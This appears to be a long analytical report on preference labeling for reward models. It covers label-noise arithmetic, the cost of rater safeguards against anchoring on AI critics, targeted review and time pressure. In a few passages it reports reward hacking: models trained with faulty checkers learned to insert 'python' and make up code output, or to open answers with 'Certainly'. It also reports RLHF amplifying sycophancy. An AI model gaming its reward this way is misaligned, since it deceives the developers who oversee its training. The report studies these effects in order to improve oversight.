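The term 1 − 2e shows how much wrong labels shrink the measured difference between a good reward model and a bad one. Suppose one reward model misjudges 10% of comparisons and another misjudges 20%. If every label is right, the models disagree with the labels 10% and 20% of the time, a gap of ten points. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the better model disagrees with 34% of them and the worse one with 38%. The gap is now four points, which is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 of its former size.

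Random errors don't change which model ranks higher on average, but the developer needs more labels to detect the smaller gap. Chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many.

The same factor appears in work on preference data. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies a training method that works without a reward model. It proves that the trained AI falls short of the best possible one by an amount at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) divided by the square root of the number of labels. Keeping that bound constant therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The proof assumes a simplified model and a known error rate.

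This gives a break-even rule. Suppose a safeguard lowers the error rate from e₀ to e₁ and multiplies the time per label by t. In the same paid hours, the team produces 1/t as many labels, but it needs only ((1 − 2e₀)/(1 − 2e₁))² times as many. The safeguard therefore pays if

t < ((1 − 2e₁) / (1 − 2e₀))²

Lowering the error rate from 30% to 25% justifies spending up to (0.5/0.4)² = 1.56 times as long on each comparison, so a 60-second comparison could take up to 94 seconds. A five-point improvement justifies much more extra time when raters are close to guessing.

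| Error rate without and with the safeguard | Time per label it justifies |
|---|---|
| 45% → 40% | 4.00 times |
| 40% → 35% | 2.25 times |
| 30% → 25% | 1.56 times |
| 20% → 15% | 1.36 times |
| 10% → 5% | 1.27 times |

High error rates may be common. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that noise in widely used preference datasets ranges from slight to nearly 50%, although some of that noise is probably honest disagreement about which answer is better.

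The rule is approximate because the theorem gives a sufficient number of labels, which may be more than the team needs. For repeated votes on one item, a direct calculation gives a slightly higher limit than the rule does: a safeguard that cuts the error rate from 30% to 25% is worthwhile if each label takes up to about 1.7 times as long.

### Measured safeguards against the rule

In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, judging first raised the average score from 74% to 76% and the time from 41 seconds to 55. If those scores are treated as error rates of 26% and 24%, the gain would justify taking 1.17 times as long, but judging first took 1.34 times as long. To break even, people who judged first would have had to score about 78%.

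This calculation is only an illustration, because the puzzles had more than two possible answers, acceptable answers earned half marks, and the two-point gain could be due to chance. The table applies the same calculation to three other changes described earlier.

| Change | Accuracy | Time justified | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first, with a clock (Swaroop and colleagues) | 74% → 76% | 1.17 times | 1.34 times |
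| Three passages instead of an AI explanation (*To Believe or Not To Believe*) | 81% → 83% | 1.13 times | 1.32 times |
| Ten paragraphs instead of an AI explanation (Si and colleagues) | 74% → 73% | 0.92 times | 2.49 times |
| Copying out a supporting passage (McDonnell and colleagues) | 65% → 80% | 4.00 times | 1.07 times |

Only the last change, copying a passage, passes, and it does so easily because it took experienced workers just two extra seconds. Those workers were judging web pages without seeing an AI's opinion, so the result doesn't show that copying prevents anchoring. A team worried only about independent errors would do better to skip the other three changes and collect more labels.

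### Developers who chose volume

Anthropic made a similar choice in 2022. As Coyne describes it, the company banned a few workers who did very poor work, but otherwise didn't select them by label quality or by agreement with its researchers. It hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. In the same year, OpenAI was more selective with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and counted it against annotators if their agreement with its researchers was below 75%.

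According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Each contributed around 4% on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect the result.

Later experiments support the bet for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. Results still followed the same trend as with clean labels, though slightly less tightly, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons.

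*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of a related kind of training, in which a program or another AI model checks each answer instead of a person. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test even though the checker was wrong on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when the checker was correct. But a Llama model collapsed when the checker was wrong on 30%, so a developer can't assume that every model tolerates this many errors.

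### When raters follow the same critique

Now suppose three raters compare the two file-opening functions, and all of them read the false comment that answer B is insecure. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, people followed 59% of the AI's weak recommendations when they saw them at once and 44% when they judged first. If p is the chance that each rater follows the critic to the wrong answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the three do so:

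chance that the majority is wrong = 3p² − 2p³

| Raters per item | Majority wrong, critique first (p = 59%) | Majority wrong, judging first (p = 44%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 44% |
| 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 25 | 82% | 27% |

Additional raters help when the safeguard is in place, but without it each additional pair makes the wrong verdict more likely. The break-even rule can't account for this difference because it only works for error rates below one half. Above that rate, no number of extra labels makes up for the missing safeguard.

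The example assumes two possible answers and raters who all read the same wrong critique, decide separately, and are equally likely to follow it. Its percentages come from puzzles with several answers, where some of the recommendations people followed were acceptable. In real comparisons, the chance of following a wrong critique could be above or below 50%.

Averages can also mislead here, because some wrong critiques are more persuasive than others. Suppose half of them fool 70% of raters and the other half fool 18%. The average is still 44%, but a majority of three is now wrong 43% of the time. With very many raters that figure rises to 50%, because the majority is fooled by every persuasive critique and by none of the weak ones. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this: when something makes most of a group wrong together, adding members can't correct those cases. A safeguard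 therefore has to ensure that even the persuasive critiques fool fewer than half of raters, which a good average on planted errors doesn't guarantee.

Many developers collect only one rating per comparison, so they can't take a majority vote. The reward model has a similar effect because it combines ratings across comparisons. Suppose the critic makes the same false objection in a thousand pairs of file-opening functions. If 59% of raters follow it, a reward model that fits their choices will score the insecure function 0.36 points above the safe one under the Bradley–Terry formula. If 44% follow it, the safe function will score 0.24 points higher. Collecting another thousand ratings would only make the same ranking more certain.

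The raters don't have to influence one another for this to happen, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also note of strained raters.

### What training does with a shared error

The safeguard would still hardly seem worthwhile if judged only by how many labels it corrects. If the critic is wrong on 5% of items, cutting the share of wrong majorities on those items from 63% to 41% corrects only about one final label in a hundred.

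But training can multiply the effect of those few labels. If the reward model has learned to reward the insecure path check, the AI can raise its score by writing that check whenever a program opens a file, even in programs unlike any the raters saw. A mistake in 1% of the labels could then turn up in most of the AI's file-handling code. The AI can't exploit random mistakes this way, because no feature of an answer predicts them.

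*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) mathematically analyzes a well-known case in which raters tend to favor answers that agree with the user. Even if the data covers both sides of an issue, the reward model can learn to reward agreement itself, and training then pushes the AI towards agreeing.

The clearest experiments use an automatic checker. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals, using checkers with different faults. Random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker, because the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

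When the magic word was "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64%. The model began its answers with the word and mostly kept its reasoning correct. The harm therefore depended on what kind of answer the fault rewarded.

A checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the results. One faulty checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and another accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, probably because it trained the model to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

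Faults that caused correct answers to be rejected usually did less damage, since the model could learn to avoid whatever triggered them. This helps less when raters compare answers, because a rater who wrongly rejects answer B also rewards answer A.

The faulty checker in these experiments rewarded the same trick throughout training, whereas a reward model learns a human rater's mistake only if the labels repeat it often enough. Rater mistakes may therefore do a different amount of damage than the checker did.

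Consistent errors aren't always harmful, either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and found that a systematic shift in the ratings hardly changed their performance, while random errors gradually lowered it. The AI can't exploit a shift that affects all answers alike. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their review that the outcome depends more on whether the model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

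### Which wrong labels do the most damage

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. It took 33% to halve the gap for the larger model.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners left the reward models largely intact, but reversing them on the 30% with the closest scores nearly destroyed what the models had learned. The smaller model switched its preference on 23% of pairs in the first case and 40% in the second.

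This is worrying because critics probably mislead raters most on close pairs. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people switched to the AI's answer far more often when they had little confidence in their own.

The simulated noise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also fell mostly on close pairs, yet the trend held. That noise always left the better answer with at least an even chance of winning, whereas Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. As with the three raters, the outcome seems to depend on whether the rate of a particular kind of error exceeds 50%.

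The usual test of a reward model can miss this sort of damage. With 10% of labels reversed at random, the share of test pairs that Wu's smaller model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, picking the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The reward model's scores still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching them would have seen apparent progress.

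### Quantity against quality on a fixed budget

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) looked for the best way to divide a labeling budget. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no versions of standard language tests. Accurate labels cost one unit each, and labels from a much smaller AI model, which made more mistakes, cost a tenth of a unit. The table shows the best mix they found at each budget.

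| Budget (price of one accurate label = 1) | Share of cheap labels in the best mix | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A team should buy only cheap labels if it has little money and only accurate ones if it has plenty. With a budget in between, it does best to train on many cheap labels first and finish with accurate ones. Cheap labels stop helping once the model being trained has learned what it can from them. They all came from one small model, so they probably also shared mistakes that adding more of them could not remove.

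The results favor safeguards more than the table suggests, for two reasons. Accurate labels cost ten times as much as cheap ones in this study, whereas the judge-first step added at most about 60% to the time per item in the experiments. Larger models also needed fewer labels to learn a task, which weakens the case for volume, and today's models are far larger than the ones Mallen and Belrose trained. However, their accurate labels were correct by definition, which no safeguard can guarantee.

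*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found a similar crossover in preference data. A simple classifier learned from 500 original labels and then labeled many more pairs. Training on the classifier's labels beat training on the 500 originals alone, but training directly on somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels worked better still.

At a much larger scale, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs helped steadily. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 290,000 pairs from the checked collection, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Human annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents. They fully verified fewer than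 500,000 pairs, and software checked tens of millions more. The project shows that carefully selected pairs can improve a model more than a larger number of unchecked ones, but it does not show that slowing down each rater would have the same effect.

A developer can also collect labels quickly and discount the bad ones afterwards. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used a small set of high-quality comparisons to learn how much weight to give each of about 155,000 ordinary ones. On science, mathematics and coding questions, this reduced the reward model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts preferences, by 15% compared with weighting all labels equally. The method doesn't slow the ordinary raters, but it needs a trustworthy reference set. If the raters who built that set had read the same critic, the weights could favor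 labels that repeat the critic's mistakes.

Occasional accurate feedback may be enough to offset milder errors. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals during training. Using the correct checker at one step in ten largely fixed the cases where learning had leveled off, but the cases where it had collapsed needed the correct checker at every second step.

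### Making errors less alike

People share mistakes even without an AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, unaided participants were right 67.8% of the time on average. Majority voting raised accuracy to 70.5%, but it could have reached 75.6% if their errors had been independent. AI help during diagnosis made people more accurate and their remaining errors less alike, so voting helped more. A good AI critic may therefore remove more shared errors than it creates, and a team that dropped its critic to avoid anchoring could end up with more shared errors.

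*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 theoretical result by Ladha, who showed that a majority vote benefits when different groups tend to make opposite mistakes. This suggests that a team already collecting three ratings per comparison could reduce shared errors by giving each rater a critique from a different AI model. Reading time would stay the same, and one false objection would no longer reach all three raters.

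The benefit would depend on how different the critics are. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading AI judges together were worth only about two independent votes. Three critics with similar training might well raise the same false objection to answer B in different words.

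## Should every item be protected, or only high-stakes and disputed ones?

Protecting only doubtful items prevents more errors per hour, but protecting every item prevents more errors in total. The choice depends mainly on how well the method for flagging doubtful items catches the critic's mistakes. Every method misses some, so a team that protects only flagged items also needs to check a random sample of the rest.

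### The case for each policy

A team that protects every item doesn't have to guess where the critic is wrong. In the file-opening comparison, a confident critic could raise the false objection to answer B during a routine coding task and convince every rater who reads it. The item would look neither high-stakes nor disputed, so a targeted safeguard would probably miss it.

Protecting every item also keeps the data uniform. Suppose a team protects coding comparisons but not essays. Raters will follow the critic more often on essays, so the reward model will learn more of the critic's preferences for essays than for code. If agreement with the critic later rises, the team has to work out whether the critic improved, the raters became careless or the trigger began flagging different items for protection.

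One argument for protecting only high-stakes and disputed items is that most critiques are right. If the critic is wrong on one item in ten, raters who apply a safeguard to every item spend nine-tenths of that time on items where the critic made no mistake. On those items, the safeguard can also lead raters to reject good advice. Targeting also frees time for a stronger safeguard on the items most likely to need one.

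### A rule for each item

Both policies can be judged by the same calculation. Protecting an item is worthwhile if

chance that the critic is wrong × drop in overreliance × harm of an error > cost of the added time + loss from rejecting correct critiques

Suppose the critic is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and a trigger flags 200 items, including 60 of those 100. Suppose also that a judge-first step adds 14 seconds and cuts overreliance by 15 percentage points, as it did in Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles. Leaving aside the loss from rejecting correct critiques, the policies compare as follows.

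| Items protected | Wrong critiques among them | Added time | Errors averted | Added time per error averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 3.9 hours | 15 | 16 minutes |
| The 200 flagged | 60 | 0.8 hours | 9 | 5 minutes |
| A random 200 | 20 | 0.8 hours | 3 | 16 minutes |
| The 800 not flagged | 40 | 3.1 hours | 6 | 31 minutes |

The last row matters most to a team that already protects the flagged items, because it shows the cost of protecting the rest. At $15 an hour, preventing an error costs about $1.30 among the flagged items and $7.80 among the others. A team should therefore protect nothing if a wrong label does less than $1.30 of harm, only the flagged items if it does between $1.30 and $7.80, and everything if it does more.

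Nobody knows the true figure, but it is usually higher for shared errors than for random ones. If the 40 unflagged wrong critiques all make the same objection to safe file-handling code, a rule applied to one item at a time will understate the value of protecting them.

The loss term is a reason to protect only the flagged items. Of all 1,000 items, 900 have correct critiques, so if the step makes raters wrongly reject an additional 1.7% of those, the new errors cancel the 15 it prevents. The flagged items include only 140 correct critiques, and the break-even figure for them is 6.4%. A loss above 1.7% is plausible, since the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study were two points less accurate on the AI's correct findings when they judged first. A drop of that size would add 18 errors if the team protected every item, but only about three if it protected the flagged ones.

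The targeted step may take longer per item than the table assumes. When Swaroop and colleagues mixed different kinds of help in one session under time pressure, judging first added 23 seconds. At that rate, protecting the flagged items would take 1.3 hours, which is still a third of the time needed to protect every item.

The team could instead spend the full 3.9 hours on the 200 flagged items, or 70 seconds each. That would be enough time to judge first and also check one decisive claim against passages an AI has found. To avert 15 errors, the two steps together would have to cut overreliance by 25 points instead of 15.

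### Giving doubtful items more time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct test of targeting a safeguard while keeping total time equal. The safeguard was time to think. Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether a student would pass a class, using ten facts such as past failures, absences and the parents' education, and they saw an AI's prediction from the start. To encourage anchoring, the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right much less often.

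In the first experiment, 47 people practiced on 15 students and then judged 36 more in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student. They couldn't move on early. For eight students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction of medium confidence. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The trend was statistically significant, but the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 points.

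On the other 28 items, disagreement stayed near 10% however long people had, even though the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. Extra time seems to help raters much more when they know enough to spot a mistake.

Rastogi and colleagues then proved that the best way to divide a fixed amount of time is to give the minimum to items on which the AI is confident and the rest to items on which it is unsure. The proof assumes that more time never lowers accuracy on the unsure items and never raises it on the confident ones. They recommend keeping the minimum above zero, because the AI's confidence may be unreliable.

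The second experiment tested this policy on 479 people. The AI now used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information it lacked. Its confidence was low for half of the 40 students. All four groups with AI help had the same average time per student.

| Group | Seconds when the AI was confident | Seconds when it was unsure | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and unsure |
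|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 17.5 | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 | 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 10 | 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly differed. Without an explanation, targeting the extra time did about as well as assigning it at random. When people also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high", they did significantly better on the items where the AI was wrong and unsure. These items made up about a quarter of the total, so a gain of six or seven points on them could raise overall accuracy by less than two points. People who saw the confidence label still did far worse on these items than people who never saw the AI's prediction.

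Unexplained targeting may also have made people distrust the AI. On items where the AI was confident, the group with unexplained extra time agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. The researchers suspect that long waits on the AI's worst items made it look less reliable than it was. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure trust directly. It also had no group that saw the AI's confidence without getting extra time, so seeing the confidence may alone explain the improvement.

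Raters are likely to read meaning into any safeguard that appears on only some items. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a related problem among clinicians. Withholding the AI's advice on cases where it might mislead them reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment. The researchers had expected that telling clinicians the advice was missing could itself change their decisions. A labeling team should likewise test how raters behave on items without the safeguard, since they may take its absence as a sign that the critic is right.

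### What should trigger the safeguard?

The table compares five triggers. A team can combine them because they fail in different ways, but the first four can all miss a persuasive mistake by a confident critic on an ordinary item.

| Trigger | What it finds | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Items where a single error could do serious harm | Common errors on dull items can do more harm in training |
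| Rater disagreement | Items that divide raters | Raters misled by the same critique agree |
| Low critic confidence | Items where the critic is unsure | A confident wrong critique gets through |
| Past rater behavior | Raters who often follow wrong critiques | Careful raters can still meet a critique they can't judge |
| Random sampling | Every kind of error, in proportion to how common it is | It protects few of the items that need it |

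A rule that protects high-stakes items reduces the most serious individual errors, and teams can apply it before anyone has rated the item. But stakes are a weak guide to whether the critic is right, and they are hard to judge from one comparison. A request to open a file for a school project looks harmless, yet the AI could reuse the coding habit it learns there in a bank's software.

Disagreement looks like a more direct sign of trouble. Suppose two raters see the same wrong critique, and each has a chance p of following it. If they decide separately, then

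chance that they disagree = 2p(1 − p)

chance that both are wrong = p²

If each rater has a 59% chance of being wrong, as in the timed puzzles, two raters disagree 48% of the time and are both wrong 35% of the time. If the critique fools 90% of raters, they disagree only 18% of the time and are both wrong 81% of the time. Disagreement therefore becomes a worse trigger for safeguards as the critique becomes more misleading.

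A team can fix much of this by hiding the critique from one of the two raters. If 90% of people follow the critique into a mistake that only 30% would make alone, a blind rater and an assisted rater will disagree 66% of the time. However, a second rating of a one-minute comparison takes 60 seconds, over four times as long as the judge-first step in the worked example. Using disagreement as a trigger therefore adds little rating time only if the team already collects more than one rating per item.

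Measuring the critic's confidence takes no rater time. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. They sent a sentence to people if that share was 62% or less. The AI was wrong on about 236 of 1,918 sentences. The 280 it was least sure about, or 15% of the total, contained about 111 of those errors. The other 125 or so were above the threshold, where the system accepted the AI's rating without human review.

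That is a good trigger by most standards, since the flagged sentences were about five times as likely to contain an error, but it missed more than half of the errors. Running one model many times can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to report its accuracy, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

But sending every sentence to people would not have fixed this. Majority votes by unaided raters were right 80.6% of the time across the whole set, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. On sentences where the AI was confident, it was more accurate than even raters who had help. A safeguard that makes raters more independent on such items could lower accuracy, the loss term in the rule.

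A team can also apply safeguards to certain raters instead of certain items. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, two easy planted errors were enough to identify most of the people who habitually followed the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes tracking a person's trust in the AI after each interaction and intervening only when that trust is very high or very low. For example, someone who trusts the AI too little might get extra support for its recommendation.

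However, a good record doesn't guarantee that a rater will catch later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of clinical AI, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in how AI works. A record can also go out of date as raters tire or a new critic makes different mistakes, so the team has to keep planting errors, including hard ones.

### What annotators can't see when AI chooses the items

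A recent dataset shows both what people save and what they can miss when an AI picks what they review. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) collects AI judges' comments on step-by-step records of AI agents that handled customer service requests or analyzed data by writing code. Three data scientists with more than ten years' experience marked each problem a judge reported as correct, correctly located but poorly reasoned, or something the judge should not have flagged.

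The reviewers saw only records in which a judge had flagged at least one step. Reviewing a record took about 20 minutes for customer service and 30 for coding, so one pass through all 225 took roughly 80 hours. To illustrate the burden, the paper cites a different coding benchmark, on which people need about two hours to annotate one record from scratch.

Little of the time saved came from skipping records. If each agent tried each task once, there were 280 records, and the judges' flags ruled out only 55. Annotators saved time mainly by assessing a reported problem instead of searching every step for problems themselves. In a similar design, the trigger alone would therefore probably save little time when the judges flag most items.

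The annotators rejected 287 of the 1,131 flags, or 25%. The rejection rate depended heavily on the judge. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B produced 453 flags, of which annotators rejected 41%. At high effort, it produced 430, of which they rejected 16%. False alarms from an error-prone judge waste time, but the team can at least count them.

This design can't count errors that no judge flagged. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their design favors precision over recall, meaning that it tests whether reported problems are real but not whether the judges found them all. Comparing judges gives a lower limit on how many errors one of them missed. In the coding records, annotators confirmed the location of 48 errors flagged by GPT-OSS-120B at high effort and 34 flagged by Qwen3, another open model, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 14 real errors.

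The annotators also read each judge's comment beside the record, and no group worked without the comments, so the study can't show whether they were anchored. Their high agreement, 0.78 out of a possible 1, doesn't rule anchoring out, because people who follow the same convincing comment also agree.

### A large test from breast screening

A much larger test of a targeted check comes from breast screening. In Europe, two radiologists normally read every scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one that used AI to select who got a second reader.

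The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or lower, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. Total readings fell 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

The design combined a universal safeguard with a targeted one. At least one radiologist read every scan, whatever its score. The AI could also mark suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more, but the software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. This resembles a judge-first step, except that radiologists could see the overall risk score from the start. The researchers wanted the score to influence radiologists, hoping they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk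 ones.

The radiologists did not always follow the score. They had instructions to call back every woman whose scan was in the highest-risk 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of these women.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because the AI also helped radiologists find cancers and the comparison group had no AI. Combining the AI's help with a second reader for every woman might have found still more. The trial does show that a team can do better overall with far fewer second readings if it has a good way to choose which cases get one, a useful AI assistant and a person looking at every case.

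To check what the trigger had also missed, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 1.76 with standard double reading. Chance could explain that difference, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI procedure was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with the AI procedure, compared with 73.8% without it. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumors, so the AI procedure's effect on those is unknown.

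A tumor that screening missed may grow until a doctor finds it as an interval cancer, whatever score the AI gave the scan. Preference labeling has no equivalent. If a rater wrongly votes for the insecure file function and the AI later writes insecure code, the developer can't easily trace the fault to that vote or learn whether the rater had a safeguard. Many comparisons have no correct answer to discover.

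### Sending only some comparisons to people

Some developers go further than targeting safeguards by sending people only selected comparisons and having an AI label the rest. In *RLTHF*, a method from Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers, trained a reward model on the labels, and then used that model to look for suspicious ones. If the reward model scored the answer GPT-4o had chosen much higher than the other, the label was probably right. If it scored that answer only slightly higher, or lower, the label conflicted with patterns in the rest of the data.

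People labeled pairs from the suspicious group, except for the most extreme conflicts, where the method reversed GPT-4o's choice. The team added the new labels, trained another reward model and repeated the process. Each human label counted several times in training so that the many AI labels wouldn't outweigh it.

The method was tested on two public datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries.

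| Measure | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with human labels | 6% | 7% |
| Reward model accuracy, before and after | 74.7% → 89.6% | 78.8% → 88.0% |
| Gain per human label, compared with choosing pairs at random | 15.9 times | 5.3 times |
| Final model's win rate, AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Final model's win rate, random human labels added | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Final model's win rate, targeted human labels added | 58.1% | 62.3% |
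| Final model's win rate, all human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The win rates measure how often another AI preferred the final model's answers to those of a model without preference training. Targeted labels even beat a full set of human ones, which the researchers attribute to the removal of noisy pairs. This is strong evidence for choosing pairs carefully, but it doesn't test anchoring, because the human labels came from the existing datasets and the people who made them hadn't seen GPT-4o's judgments.

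The trigger can also miss shared errors. If GPT-4o made the same mistake about file paths in a thousand pairs, the reward model could learn that mistake. Its scores would then strongly favor the wrong labels, and the pairs would look safe. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the safest-looking pairs, but these make up fewer than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is under 100 checks. A mistake in 1% of the safe-looking pairs would turn up less than once on average in those checks.

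A developer can also route doubtful comparisons to a stronger AI. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found that sending pairs to a strong AI judge when the reward model was unsure improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random. Using the labels for training also led to better results. This saves human time, but the strong judge can also be confidently wrong, and it won't catch the reward model's mistakes if it shares the same blind spots.

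A team that routes only a small share of comparisons to people has good reason to protect everything its raters see. If people rate only 6% of 100,000 comparisons, a 14-second step on every human rating takes 23 hours, compared with 389 hours if people rate them all. The comparisons routed to people are also the ones on which AI advice is least reliable, and in a system like the one from Microsoft, each mistake would count several times in training.

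*ACT as Human* (2025) tested a system in which an AI critic picked out labels for people to correct. With a perfect critic, people would need to review only as many labels as were wrong. When they reviewed that many, the real critic missed some mistakes, and models trained on the data did slightly worse. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap in four of six datasets and narrowed it considerably in the other two. A modest buffer is therefore a sensible starting point when deciding how many items to send for review, though it catches only mistakes that rank just below the cutoff and misses those the critic rates as very likely correct.

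### Checking a random share of the rest

The worked example showed that random sampling is inefficient as the only trigger. But it can find errors that every other trigger misses, and the team can use it to estimate how common those errors are.

Suppose the team protects the 200 flagged items and also draws 80 of the other 800 at random. New raters judge those 80 without seeing the critique, and an expert settles any disagreement with the original label. At a minute each, the blind ratings take 1.3 hours. Adding the safeguard on the flagged items brings the total to 2.1 hours plus the expert's time, still well below the 3.9 hours for protecting everything.

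If the critic is wrong on 5% of the unflagged items, a sample of 80 will contain about four wrong critiques, which is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 12%. Pooling ten such samples narrows the range to roughly 4% to 7%. It also makes rarer mistakes easier to catch. A single sample of 80 has a 45% chance of missing a mistake that affects 1% of unflagged items, but a pooled sample of 800 will almost certainly include it.

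The sample has to be random for this to work. If the team looked only at the flagged items, it would find the critic wrong 30% of the time and might conclude that 300 of the 1,000 critiques were bad, when the real number is 100. *Metric Match* (2026) describes a family of statistical methods that use a small set of human labels, usually from a random subset, to correct the bias in a large set of AI labels. In its simplest form, the correction is

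corrected average = AI's average over all items + average difference between human and AI labels in the random sample

If the critic picks the longer answer in 60% of comparisons, and people in the random sample pick it eight percentage points less often, the corrected figure is 52%. This corrects the average but not the individual labels, so the reward model could still learn the critic's preference for length. The team could respond, for instance, by adding large differences in length to its list of triggers.

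If the safeguard appears only on doubtful items, raters may infer that they can trust the critic on the rest. Adding it to some random items can also help prevent this. A team could tell raters that the safeguard appears where the critic is unsure and on some other items chosen at random. That would give them a reason for the added time, which seems to have helped in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, without implying that every unprotected critique is safe. No one has tested this combination on preference raters.

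## What happens to the safeguards when labeling must be cheap and fast?

Under tight time targets, raters can stop doing the thinking a safeguard is meant to prompt, even while it stays on the screen. Researchers have measured this effect with a similar check in hospitals. For preference labeling, the evidence is fragmentary, and no study has followed a safeguard through a production deadline.

### How a safeguard turns into a formality

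Suppose a supplier, the company that hires raters for a developer, sets a target of 60 seconds per comparison. The developer then adds a judge-first step that takes 20 seconds to do properly. Raters who want to meet the target have 40 seconds left to read the two answers and the critique. Some will skim the code, and others will click either button just to see the critique. Their logs will look the same as a careful rater's. If the supplier also scores raters on how often they agree with one another, copying the critic may raise their scores.

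| Step | What researchers and reporters have found | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sets a time target | Many raters with targets find them too short | The targets leave no room for safeguards |
| The safeguard adds seconds | Experiments have timed them | Raters bear the cost |
| Raters complete the form without the thinking | Nurses do this with mandatory double-checks, and some raters have used AI to do their work | Time targets cause it among raters who see a critic |
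| Quality scores reward following the critic | Some developers have judged raters by agreement | Raters notice and adjust |

The target could also tighten over time. If the supplier bases it on how long comparisons usually take, raters who skip the safeguard lower the target for everyone. In the example, careful raters need 80 seconds. If half the team skips the safeguard, the average falls to 70 seconds, and every careful rater would miss a new target set at that level.

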